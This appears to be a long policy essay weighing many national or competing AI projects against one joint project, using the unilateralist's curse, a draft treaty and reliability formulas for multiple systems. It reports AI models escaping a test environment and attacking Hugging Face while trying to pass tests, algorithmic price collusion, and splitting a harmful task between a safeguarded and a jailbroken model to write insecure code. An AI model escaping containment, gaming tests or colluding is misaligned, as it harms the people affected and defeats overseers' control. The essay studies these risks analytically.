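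### The One Ring and the free press

Another argument against a single project is that it would be like the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate others and corrupts even people who mean well. If one project gained enough power to rule the world, everyone else would live at its mercy. This would be wrong even if its leaders were kind, just as slavery is wrong under a kind master.

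Another part of the argument is that the leaders might not stay kind. People with roughly equal power depend on one another, which pushes them to behave decently. Someone who no longer needs anyone else no longer feels that pressure, and an organisation with that much power attracts people who want it for themselves. Several projects would preserve some of the pressure. But three projects would still concentrate a great deal of power, and their owners could collude. The comparison deliberately presents one side, and someone could accept it and still think a single project may turn out to be the best option.

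Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applies the argument about values to everyday information. In March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that people would soon get nearly everything they read or look up through AI assistants. He argued that no assistant can be unbiased, because people disagree about politics, religion and morals. In his view, democracies solved the same problem in newspapers with a free and diverse press, so AI assistants must be diverse too. He mentioned a project in India to fine-tune Llama 2 in all 22 official languages, and another to give people in Senegal, where doctors are few, medical information in local languages.

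Most countries can't afford to build a leading model, so LeCun wants them to adapt open ones. He presented a plan for this, Project Tapestry, at the United Nations in 2026 (transcript in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Each region would train a shared global model on its own cultural material, exchanging only parameters and keeping its texts at home. Any government, company or university could then fine-tune the result for its own population. People from India, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Japan and several European countries attended a first workshop in Paris in May.

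Tapestry would produce many assistants from one parent model. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects a small number of dominant open platforms, much as Linux dominates computing infrastructure. This would satisfy the third part of the pluralist case but not the first. A country's newspapers can publish very different opinions while taking their foreign news from one agency, and if the agency makes a mistake, they all print it. Similarly, assistants built on Tapestry could give different answers about religion and politics and still share a security flaw.

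The press is also a poor analogy for misuse. Rival newspapers can correct a false story, but if one model helps an attacker, other models' answers don't prevent the harm. In 2024 LeCun cited studies in which language models gave people trying to make biological weapons no more help than a search engine and a library. That evidence is now dated, since by 2025 several companies' own tests could no longer rule out that their models would give meaningful help. At the UN he still called such dangers widely overstated. In the 2024 interview, however, he accepted a minimum set of guardrails that everybody would agree on, to which each community could add its own.

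### From rival companies to different countries

Most of these arguments are about competition between companies, and only LeCun's mentions culture. Five companies in California can compete fiercely and still share a legal system, a labour market and a government.

The best reason to want AI projects in different countries is that companies in the same country share a government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a state has far more physical power than any company on its territory, so it can monitor a company and seize it by force if it becomes dangerous. Rival companies in one country can therefore check each other, but they can't protect anyone from their common government. If several governments have a real share of control over AI, the others can oppose one that turns authoritarian. The American order that cut off access to Fable in June 2026 shows how easily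 one government can act. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about state control over AI, citing the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

This argument supports involving several governments, whether or not their cultures differ. Britain and Canada could restrain the United States although the three have much in common, and India has many languages but only one national government. A country may not need its own model to restrain another, since MacAskill notes that countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell the United States the machines it needs. A project far behind the leaders can do little to restrain them, although its engineers might still recognise misconduct.

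National borders also weaken some of the benefits of competition. Davidson and Hadshar note that if Western projects were spread across several countries, racing would be harder to regulate, which would strengthen the case for merging them. That merger would also concentrate more power than one among American companies. Borders may also weaken competition on safety, which depends on customers who can compare products and switch. A ministry that buys a domestic model for reasons of sovereignty is unlikely to replace it with a safer foreign one.

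Forethought does not welcome every kind of difference. Its 2026 paper on world government favours a coalition of democracies over one of all countries, partly because of a survey in 24 countries. In that survey, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

They also argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, while extending the coalition to all eight billion people adds fewer than two more. By this measure, avoiding autocracy matters much more than including every culture. But the measure assumes that moral diversity grows with the number of people, and Hui would object that the citizens of nine rich democracies may have similar ideas about what technology is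 for. Anyone who thinks the cultural part of the pluralist case is important has to reject this way of counting.

### A blind spot in every project

The main objection to the pluralist case is that separate projects may share the same flaws. They train similar networks on much of the same text, read the same research and sometimes learn from each other's models. If they all use the same method to keep AI under control, a hidden defect in that method could make it fail in every project. Rivals would not expose the defect, because none of them would know to look for it. LeCun, who champions diversity, also thinks the industry lacks it. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes his attack on AI's "monoculture" at the VivaTech conference.

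Pluralists can reply that a single project is no better protected against blind spots, and that several projects have at least some chance of noticing what one of them missed. On this view, shared blind spots are a reason to make projects more different by funding other methods and training on other data, and LeCun has founded a company on the bet that language models are not the way to human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that much safety research requires.

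The reply works well for backups. If ten projects share a defect and an eleventh does not, the eleventh can keep a hospital running. But where a single accident could be catastrophic, the reply is not enough, and pluralists have to show that the added projects will find and fix more defects than they spread.

Cultural differences could help people find problems. In Norton's anecdote about the web standards body, Chinese and Japanese participants noticed a problem with family terms that a European programmer had overlooked. But they noticed it because they were in the same room, working on a common standard. Separate national projects that keep their methods secret would lose much of that advantage.

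## The case for few AI projects under common rules

People who want the world to have few AI projects, or only one, worry that a new project can make mistakes that the others may be unable to undo, even if it also catches mistakes that they miss, as pluralists expect. If one developer publishes a model that helps people make a pathogen, careful developers elsewhere cannot take it back. People who hold this view usually also want governments to agree on common rules. That is a separate demand, since governments could impose common rules on fifty projects or leave a single project unregulated.

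### The most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can act alone and everyone has to live with the result. In one example, each of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Suppose cooling would do more harm than good, and every nation studies the question honestly and wants what is best for the world. Because the evidence is incomplete, some nations overestimate the value of cooling and others underestimate it. Nineteen conclude that it would be harmful and do nothing. The twentieth, which has made the largest overestimate, releases the particles and cools the whole world.

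When any one actor can take a step alone, the highest estimate of its value decides whether it happens, even if the average estimate is about right. The more actors there are, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the true value. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, if the typical error is as large as the harm, four actors are enough for about an even chance that at least one takes the harmful step. Nobody in the model is greedy or reckless, so better motives wouldn't solve the problem.

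Publishing information can work in the same way. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine The Progressive, who thought that secrecy fuelled the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to judge whether this did harm. A developer who releases the weights of a dangerous model makes a similar decision on everyone's behalf.

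Cultural diversity could make the unilateralist's curse worse, because the more developers' estimates of a danger vary, the more likely it is that at least one is badly wrong. Developers in twenty different societies will probably disagree more than developers who went to the same universities and read the same newspapers. Bostrom and his co-authors don't discuss culture, but this follows from their model.

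### Letting the group decide

An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it alone. If only one of twenty actors wants to go ahead, that actor has probably overestimated the benefits, and so should require stronger evidence than if nobody else could act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, uses this point to argue that the curse is not a general flaw of collective action. Bostrom and his co-authors accept the mathematics but doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. The calculation also requires a rough idea of how many others could act, which is hard to get when projects are secret.

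"The Unilateralist's Curse" therefore proposes that actors leave the decision to the group. It argues that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member act, would help. The tallest member is no wiser than anyone else, but is as likely to be too cautious as too bold, so the group no longer leans towards action. A majority vote works even better because one extreme estimate can't decide the outcome.

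A single AI project resembles the rule that lets the tallest member decide. It avoids the curse even if its managers have no special wisdom, but everyone depends on their judgement. Several projects that agree to obey a vote also avoid the curse, and they can correct one another's errors. Cultural diversity then helps, because people from different societies are less likely to share a bias. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for common rules than for having few projects.

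National rules are not enough, because the country most in favour of a risky step will allow it. A broader agreement has a precedent. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. The scientists did not have to merge their many laboratories, but they belonged to one profession and had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

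Deciding who should vote is also hard. If only countries with advanced projects can vote, a country that gave up AI because it thought the danger too great loses its say, and the remaining voters are more optimistic. Another country might take part and then ignore any result it dislikes.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, objects that history does not support the case against unilateral action. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this doubt themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. The three writers reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that people in earlier times may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is strong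 for whistleblowing but much weaker for technologies that could kill millions, because Ellsberg's leak could not have caused harm on that scale.

### One authority at the top

A world in which a single authority makes the final decisions would not have this problem. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls such a world order a singleton. This authority can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge.

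Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. States in an arms race may all prefer to stop, but none can safely stop alone. A singleton has no rivals to race, and could prevent one state or group from using a technological lead to dominate everyone else.

A singleton might enforce only a few conditions, such as basic security, and let people pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. So someone who shares Hui's wish for many ways of life could in principle accept an authority that only enforced rules against catastrophic harm. A world with hundreds of AI systems could also become a singleton, because Bostrom's definition includes a world in which all advanced cultures come to accept the same fundamental values.

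His later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), explains why the world might need such an authority. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if it reaches a level of technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people change how they govern themselves. For example, cheap biology tools might let anyone with basic training kill millions, or a new weapon might give whoever strikes first a decisive advantage. Governments often can't stop crimes before they happen or enforce worldwide agreements. Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and much stronger global governance. If AI made such weapons easy to develop, governments would have to police every additional capable project.

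In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming vulnerable, because he has not seen data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also warns against designing policy around extreme and unlikely cases. In 2025, some AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is some evidence of such a change, but it comes from tests rather than attacks and does not establish a trend, so Hanson's doubt is still reasonable.

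### When no single system is to blame

Most safety research tries to make one AI system do what its owners want. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that humanity could go extinct because of AI even if no single person, company or machine caused it.

In his main story, companies buy software that makes better business decisions than their managers. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly all automate. The automated companies start to trade mostly with each other, and they build factories that can run without people. They also sell excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on these companies too much to stop them, and the companies eventually use up the farmland, water and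 oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with different companies and institutions taking the steps, and it ends the same way. In the version closest to the worry about national AI programmes, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow them or lose importance.

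Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, would not stop the process. He recommends aligning individual systems better, but also reducing competitive pressure and helping companies cooperate.

The story does not quite show that systems can destroy humanity while each serves its owners. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque and turn out to conflict with human survival, so the systems are misaligned by the end. An AI that faithfully served its shareholders would not use up their oxygen. But owners could cause this misalignment themselves. A board that reviews its AI manager's decisions every week may lose orders to a rival that reviews them once a year, and then cut back its reviews, although all the boards would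 prefer that everyone kept them. This is a believable account of how human oversight could erode, but a less convincing account of extinction, because the owners would have stronger reasons to negotiate as the danger became obvious.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, provide a more systematic list of failures between systems. They distinguish three kinds:

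- **Miscoordination** occurs when systems have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it.
- **Conflict** occurs when systems with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any.
- **Collusion** occurs when systems cooperate although people want them to compete. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

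The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, the difficulty of making believable promises, and feedback between systems that keep adapting to each other. It concludes that "Alignment is Not Enough" because even capable systems that serve their own users well can produce a disaster together.

One of its experiments tests a cultural difference directly. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two adapted models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while unadapted models failed in only two. The test was small, used an old model, and put two countries' conventions on the same road, which traffic law normally prevents. But it shows that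 local adaptation can disrupt coordination even when the systems share a goal. A shared convention would fix this without making the models otherwise alike.

Other experiments in the report show that models can fail together without any cultural difference. When Piatti and others had groups of models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In a military simulation by Rivera and others, all five language models tested showed some escalation when playing the leaders of eight nations. Neither experiment tested whether models from different countries would do worse than copies of one model.

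The evidence on misuse supports common rules more strongly. Jones and others split a harmful task between two models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model with strict safeguards and the openly harmful parts to a weaker, more permissive one. In one test, they used Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 whose safeguards they had bypassed to write code with security holes. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, while the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. One developer's weak safeguards can therefore undermine another's strong ones.

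Hammond and colleagues admit that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of decentralisation, so their list of risks cannot show whether having more systems is better overall. Some of the risks they list also come from similarity between systems. They note that systems built on the same base model may fail together and may predict each other more easily, which could help them to coordinate but also to collude.

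### Fewer places to inspect and stop

To pause AI development, governments would have to know where the most advanced training takes place, have authority over each site, and trust that nobody is continuing in secret. Two projects form only one pair of rivals that must trust each other, but twenty form 190 pairs, and a single defector could end the pause.

William MacAskill's plan for a joint project under nine founding countries relies on this advantage. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that even a short monopoly would let the developer slow down during the most rapid progress, when a pause of a few months could be very valuable. By then, AI systems could do much of the safety research, so each extra month would produce more of it than a month does today. The project could also develop less dangerous uses first and ban some military ones. MacAskill expects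 it to protect the model weights more easily, though Davidson and Hadshar were less sure of this.

These benefits depend on a long lead over outside projects. If one is only weeks behind, the monopoly has no time to spare. Having fewer projects also makes inspection easier only if someone independent inspects them.

### A draft treaty

MacAskill's draft treaty sets up an organisation modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned satellite communication as commercial infrastructure. Members may not use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model unless the organisation approves and can verify that the model won't meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation can change the limit as methods improve.

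Other countries, including China, may join as non-founding members. Countries that stay out but respect the limit and do not attack members remain "in good standing" and receive part of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the rules lose all trade related to AI. These terms are meant to make cooperating more attractive than racing or stealing.

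Votes are based on ownership, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent, all countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy shares but not votes. Releasing a model or publishing its weights would require a two-thirds majority, so the United States could do neither alone. The other members together could block the United States on major decisions but could never outvote it.

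It isn't obvious why the United States would agree to share power. MacAskill lists shared costs, foreign talent and secure supplies of chips as incentives. He adds that the other democracies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. National AI programmes may therefore help bring about a joint project, because a country with a credible alternative can demand better terms.

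Forethought's note on world government gives another reason to design such a project carefully. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might reach superintelligence before its rivals caught up. Whoever controlled that AI could then have enough economic and military power to overrule every government. The note calls this possible but not certain. It recommends fixing each country's votes in advance, because if votes depended on population, a country might gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

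### Who would check the centre?

The most serious objection is that nobody outside a single global authority could correct its errors. Bostrom raises it in his own paper on singletons, writing that "all the eggs are in one basket." If one state adopts a ruinous policy today, its citizens can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and more successful countries offer an example for reform. A bad singleton would leave people nowhere to go and no other state to intervene or serve as an example. With good enough surveillance, a singleton set up to end arms races might also last forever and lock in its values.

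The draft treaty addresses this through checks inside the project, the divided weights and the founders' shutdown switches. The switches create the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic of nine governments could stop the whole project, or threaten to do so in return for concessions. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate this problem with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A bias towards stopping may be worth these drawbacks when the danger is extreme. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this arrangement, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

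Internal checks also require the members to judge the project independently, which would be difficult if they all took advice about it from its own AI.

A monopoly may also not want to slow down. It has no rival to beat, but its members share profits in proportion to their investment, so most of them gain from releasing products sooner. Giving outsiders a share reduces their reason to race, but it also means more countries profit from faster releases. The two-thirds rule for releases helps because a minority worried about safety can delay them.

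The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, so they could learn from experience before settling the hardest questions. But a project strong enough to become a world government could ignore the deadline, and the note on world government acknowledges that giving power back would be the project's own choice. The switches and the divided weights therefore matter more than the expiry date, because they could work without the project's consent.

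The drafters have reservations of their own. Forethought describes both notes as work in progress from a line of research that their author does not plan to continue. The note on world government claims only that its recommendations become more attractive if the scenario is taken seriously, and does not endorse them all things considered. MacAskill worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and how unusual the arrangement would be. He has become more hesitant since writing his plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less dramatically and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. He also thinks that a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity.

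Most local AI would remain legal even if governments adopted the treaty. A rough calculation from its chips and training time suggests that South Korea's A.X K1 used less than a tenth of the computing power at which the limit applies. South Korea could keep such models, and other countries could keep their fine-tuned versions of Qwen or Llama, but LG's planned frontier model might need the organisation's approval. The world could then have one frontier project and hundreds of culturally distinct models, and the limit would not guarantee that those models had good safeguards.

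## How the number of systems changes the odds

Pluralists and their critics often have different accidents in mind. Pluralists think of a hospital that can stay open by switching to another AI system when one fails. Extra systems protect the hospital because it is in trouble only if several fail together. Critics think of a careless laboratory that releases something nobody can take back. A single release could be enough to cause the disaster, so every extra laboratory adds to the danger.

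All the probabilities in the worked example are illustrative. Nobody knows how likely a given AI system is to fail catastrophically, and 2 per cent is a convenient figure for the arithmetic.

### When one failure is enough

Weakest-link risk is a danger that materialises if any one system fails. Suppose the world has n systems, each of which fails with probability p over some period. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that knowing about one tells us nothing about the others. Each system gets through the period safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

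1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent for each system, the risk is 2 per cent with one system, 18.3 per cent with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 33.2 per cent with twenty. For ten systems to carry the same total risk as one, each developer would have to cut p to about 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the original level.

Laboratories are unlikely to be equally careful. Pointers Gone Wild's *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025), an essay on superintelligent AI, describes a scenario in which nine laboratories build safe systems and a tenth does not. If the tenth has a 10 per cent chance of failure and the others still have 2 per cent each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.90, or 25.0 per cent. Reducing the tenth laboratory's risk to 2 per cent would lower the total by almost seven percentage points, about as much as halving the risk at all nine others.

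In the essay's example of a weak link, Russia is alarmed that the United States and China have safe systems and hurries to build its own with stolen designs and smuggled chips. The system seems safe, so officials let it run more and more of the government. Other countries can't inspect it or invade, because Russia has nuclear weapons. The nine safe systems may even make matters worse for a while, because people who see them working well could conclude that safety is solved.

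### When most systems have to fail

Now suppose that a country's hospitals are spread evenly over ten AI systems, and that the country can cope as long as at least half of the systems work. Disaster then requires at least six failures in the same period. The chance that exactly k of n independent systems fail is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of n. For any particular six, the chance that they fail while the other four work is 0.02⁶ × 0.98⁴, about 6 in 100 billion. There are 210 ways to choose the six. Multiplying by 210 and adding the much smaller chances of seven, eight, nine or ten failures gives about one in 80 million. If every hospital used the same system, the chance of disaster would be 2 per cent.

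However, the average hospital is no safer. If the country has a thousand hospitals, about twenty lose their AI in an average period under either arrangement. With one system, usually none do and occasionally all thousand do. With ten systems, failures are more frequent, but each affects only a hundred hospitals, and the other nine hundred can take their patients. An individual hospital becomes safer only if it can switch systems. With two independent systems available, it would lose both with probability 0.04 per cent.

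### When systems share a flaw

Engineers have worried for decades that shared flaws undermine backups. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, their teaching material on reliability, Rausand and Lundteigen describe two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous rise because debris has plugged the connection they share. They distinguish the root cause (the debris) from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several items to the same root cause. Common coupling factors are shared design, software, staff or procedures. For Egypt's and Uganda's models, the coupling factor is their descent from Qwen.

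Models with different origins can still share a safety method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether layered safety techniques fail independently, and finds that several may fail under the same conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The paper is about layers of protection around AI, but the reasoning extends to different developers who rely on the same technique.

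The engineer K. N. Fleming introduced the standard way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model, in 1975. It splits each system's risk in two. A share b comes from a common cause that disables every system at once, and the rest is independent. The common cause therefore strikes with probability bp, and each system fails on its own with probability (1 − b)p. Nothing goes wrong only if the common cause stays away and every system also avoids its own failure, so the chance of at least one failure is

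1 − (1 − bp)(1 − (1 − b)p)ⁿ

If half of each system's risk is shared (b = 0.5) and p = 2%, the shared and independent parts are each 1%. The weakest-link risk for ten systems is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰, or 10.5%, compared with 18.3% when the systems are fully independent.

In the hospital case, the common cause has a 1 per cent chance of bringing down all ten systems. The chance that six or more fail separately, at 1 per cent each, is about one in five billion, which is negligible. The risk of disaster therefore rises from one in 80 million to about one in a hundred.

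| Share of each system's risk that is common (illustrative) | At least one of ten fails | At least six of ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 10% | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 13.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 1% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Similarity makes systems fail at the same time more often, which weakens redundancy but reduces weakest-link risk. A common share of only 10 per cent barely changes the weakest-link risk, but makes the hospital disaster about 160,000 times more likely. Ten partly similar systems still protect the hospitals better than one does.

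Half is a high value by the standards of industrial equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a widely used safety standard gives values between 0.5 and 10 per cent, and that the worst possible score on another checklist gives 30 per cent. Software may be different, since every copy of a program has the same bugs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor model to software in digital control systems. Two ministries that run the same unmodified AI model may have a common share close to 100 per cent for flaws in the model itself. For models from different makers, researchers have to measure how often the models err together.

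The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables everything. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that in practice it often disables only some of the equipment, so the model understates how much backups help. An alternative from 1977 treats common causes as shocks that each system may survive. Suppose a shock has a 2 per cent chance of occurring, and each system has an even chance of failing when it does. The common part of each system's risk is still 1 per cent, but the risk of the hospital disaster falls a little, to about 0.8 per cent. If a shock instead has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and each system has a one in ten chance of failing when it does, the common part is again 1 per cent, but the risk of disaster falls to about one in 40,000. How well backups will work therefore depends both on the size of the common share and on whether shared flaws tend to hit nearly every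 system or only a few.

### Could sound systems contain a rogue one?

The weakest-link formula gives the chance that something goes wrong, not the chance of a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate an initial failure from its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any way to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. They also reject a single risk equation for all AI catastrophes, because AI with conflicting goals, human misuse, organisational failure and hasty competition have different causes and may need different safeguards.

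Their objection matters most for loss of control, because other AI systems might help stop a rogue one. Let c be the probability that they succeed. The chance of at least one uncontained failure is then

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

With ten independent systems, p = 2% and c = 90%, the chance of catastrophe is 2.0 per cent, the same as for a single system with no others to contain it. Ten systems are safer than one only if containment works more than nine times in ten. The break-even value of c for n systems is roughly 1 − 1/n, which is about 50 per cent for two systems and 95 per cent for twenty. Much of the dispute over loss of control is therefore about whether c is above this value.

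Windows On Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues for a high c on the grounds that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Similarly, a misaligned superintelligence would be fatal if it were the only one, but if there were many, the outcome would depend on how computing power was divided between defence and attack. The post also argues that the difficulty of an attack probably grows faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing them in many small ones. It therefore rejects Bostrom's claim that some level of technology would devastate civilisation by default, and predicts that well-behaved AI will discover dangerous technologies early enough for people to prepare.

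Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* considers the opposite possibility, in which a safe AGI comes first but has too little defensive advantage to protect people from unsafe ones built soon afterwards. Small teams have tended to reproduce the leaders' results quickly and with far fewer resources, so the head start might be short. Defence may also be harder than attack for reasons that more intelligence does not remove. A virus can easily kill the people it infects, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone in time. The North Korean comparison is weak here because deterrence works on a government that wants to survive, while a rogue AI with copies on many computers may have less to fear.

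Containment also requires that other systems still work properly when one goes wrong. In the example where systems share half of the risk, even perfect containment of separate failures leaves the 1 per cent chance that every system fails together. With containment that good, similarity no longer reduces the risk of losing control and becomes its main source.

An incident in July 2026 showed part of the weakest-link case on a small scale, since one developer's models were enough to cause harm. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models were trying to find out how to pass the tests. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions.

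The defenders then ran into a failure shared across commercial providers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the attack records from leaving the company.

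A different system helped when similar ones failed, which supports the pluralists. But it helped because Hugging Face could run the model itself without a provider's filters, and an American open-weight model of the same quality might have done just as well. Attackers can run models this way too. The incident is also weak evidence about c for a much more capable rogue system, which might leave defenders no time to look for another model.

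### Four catastrophes, sorted

Deliberate misuse is the clearest weakest-link risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the spread of AI with the skills of hackers and virologists to make it easier for people who want to cause a catastrophe to do so. The formula needs adjusting here because attackers choose the most permissive capable model, not a random one. The first such model that anyone can download therefore adds a great deal of danger, and later ones add little.

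Windows On Theory disputes how much depends on refusals, because an attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection every time. If, again for illustration, a provider had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each suspicious request, it would have a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one in fifty. The formula that shows the public's risk rising with the number of weak systems also shows the attacker's risk of detection rising with the number of requests. But an attacker can avoid monitoring by moving to a provider that does not monitor its users, or by running a model on a private computer, so this defence still depends on the weakest provider.

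Few people dispute that the simultaneous loss of AI in hospitals, banks and public offices is a redundancy problem. National diversity is particularly useful here because models from ten American companies are all subject to the US government, a shared source of failure that most engineering checklists omit. The order that cut off Fable applied to one model, but a similar order could cover all ten. A Korean or Indian model would keep working unless it also depended on American computing services.

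Loss of control is a weakest-link risk if nobody can contain a rogue system, but it looks more like a redundancy problem if several reliable systems can contain it. Which case holds may change as AI improves. Today's systems are weak enough for people to stop them, as Hugging Face did, but evidence from current incidents may not apply to systems that can copy themselves widely or design weapons.

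Whether more systems make a lasting concentration of power or values more likely is also contested. If rival projects are strong enough to resist one another, a would-be ruler has to defeat or absorb most of them, and each additional rival makes this harder. But if the first project to reach some level of AI can overpower all the others, each additional project is one more that could get there first. An unaccountable government needs only one system to entrench itself at home, though the rest of the world may remain free. Values can also converge without a conqueror if nominally independent assistants inherit them from the same parent model.

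### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that the systems do not interact. In practice, systems trade, negotiate and give each other instructions, and this can cause harm even when no single system is faulty, as in the driving experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe. Ten systems form 45 pairs that can interact. States can also react to each other's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. This could happen without any system malfunctioning.

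The value of p also depends on how people behave, including how hard they compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which three companies developing AI at full speed face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over eighteen months. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, even though there are still three companies. The paper takes these figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as judgements for a scenario, not as estimates.

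A larger number of projects could raise or lower p. If competition among ten developers raised each one's risk from 2 to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 18.3 to 26.3 per cent. If one of them found a better safety method and shared it, so that each one's risk fell to 1 per cent, the chance would be 9.6 per cent. That is still far above the 2 per cent assumed for a single project, but a real monopoly might be less careful. If it ran a 10 per cent risk, the ten projects that share their discoveries would be slightly safer.

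Finally, systems differ in capability and in how many people use them. If only three of the ten can help make a pathogen, the weakest-link calculation for that danger should use three, which gives 5.9 per cent. For hospitals, market share matters more than the number of products. If one system serves 60 per cent of them, its failure alone would cause the disaster in the example, so the risk is again at least 2 per cent, however many smaller systems share the rest. A government could pay for several national models and still have very little redundancy if most of its hospitals kept using the same foreign one.

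## Do systems from different countries and companies fail differently?

Using ten AI systems protects a country's hospitals only if most of them keep working when one fails. Under the common-cause formula, a modest shared flaw quickly removes that protection. Long before language models existed, engineers tested whether separately built systems fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked independently from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs.

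Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others handled more than 99 per cent of the inputs correctly. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some of these shared failures involved programs from different universities. Without copying from each other, the students had found the same parts of the problem hard and made similar mistakes there.

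AI developers, who share training text and network designs, have more in common than those students did.

### Monoculture and the comparison with crops

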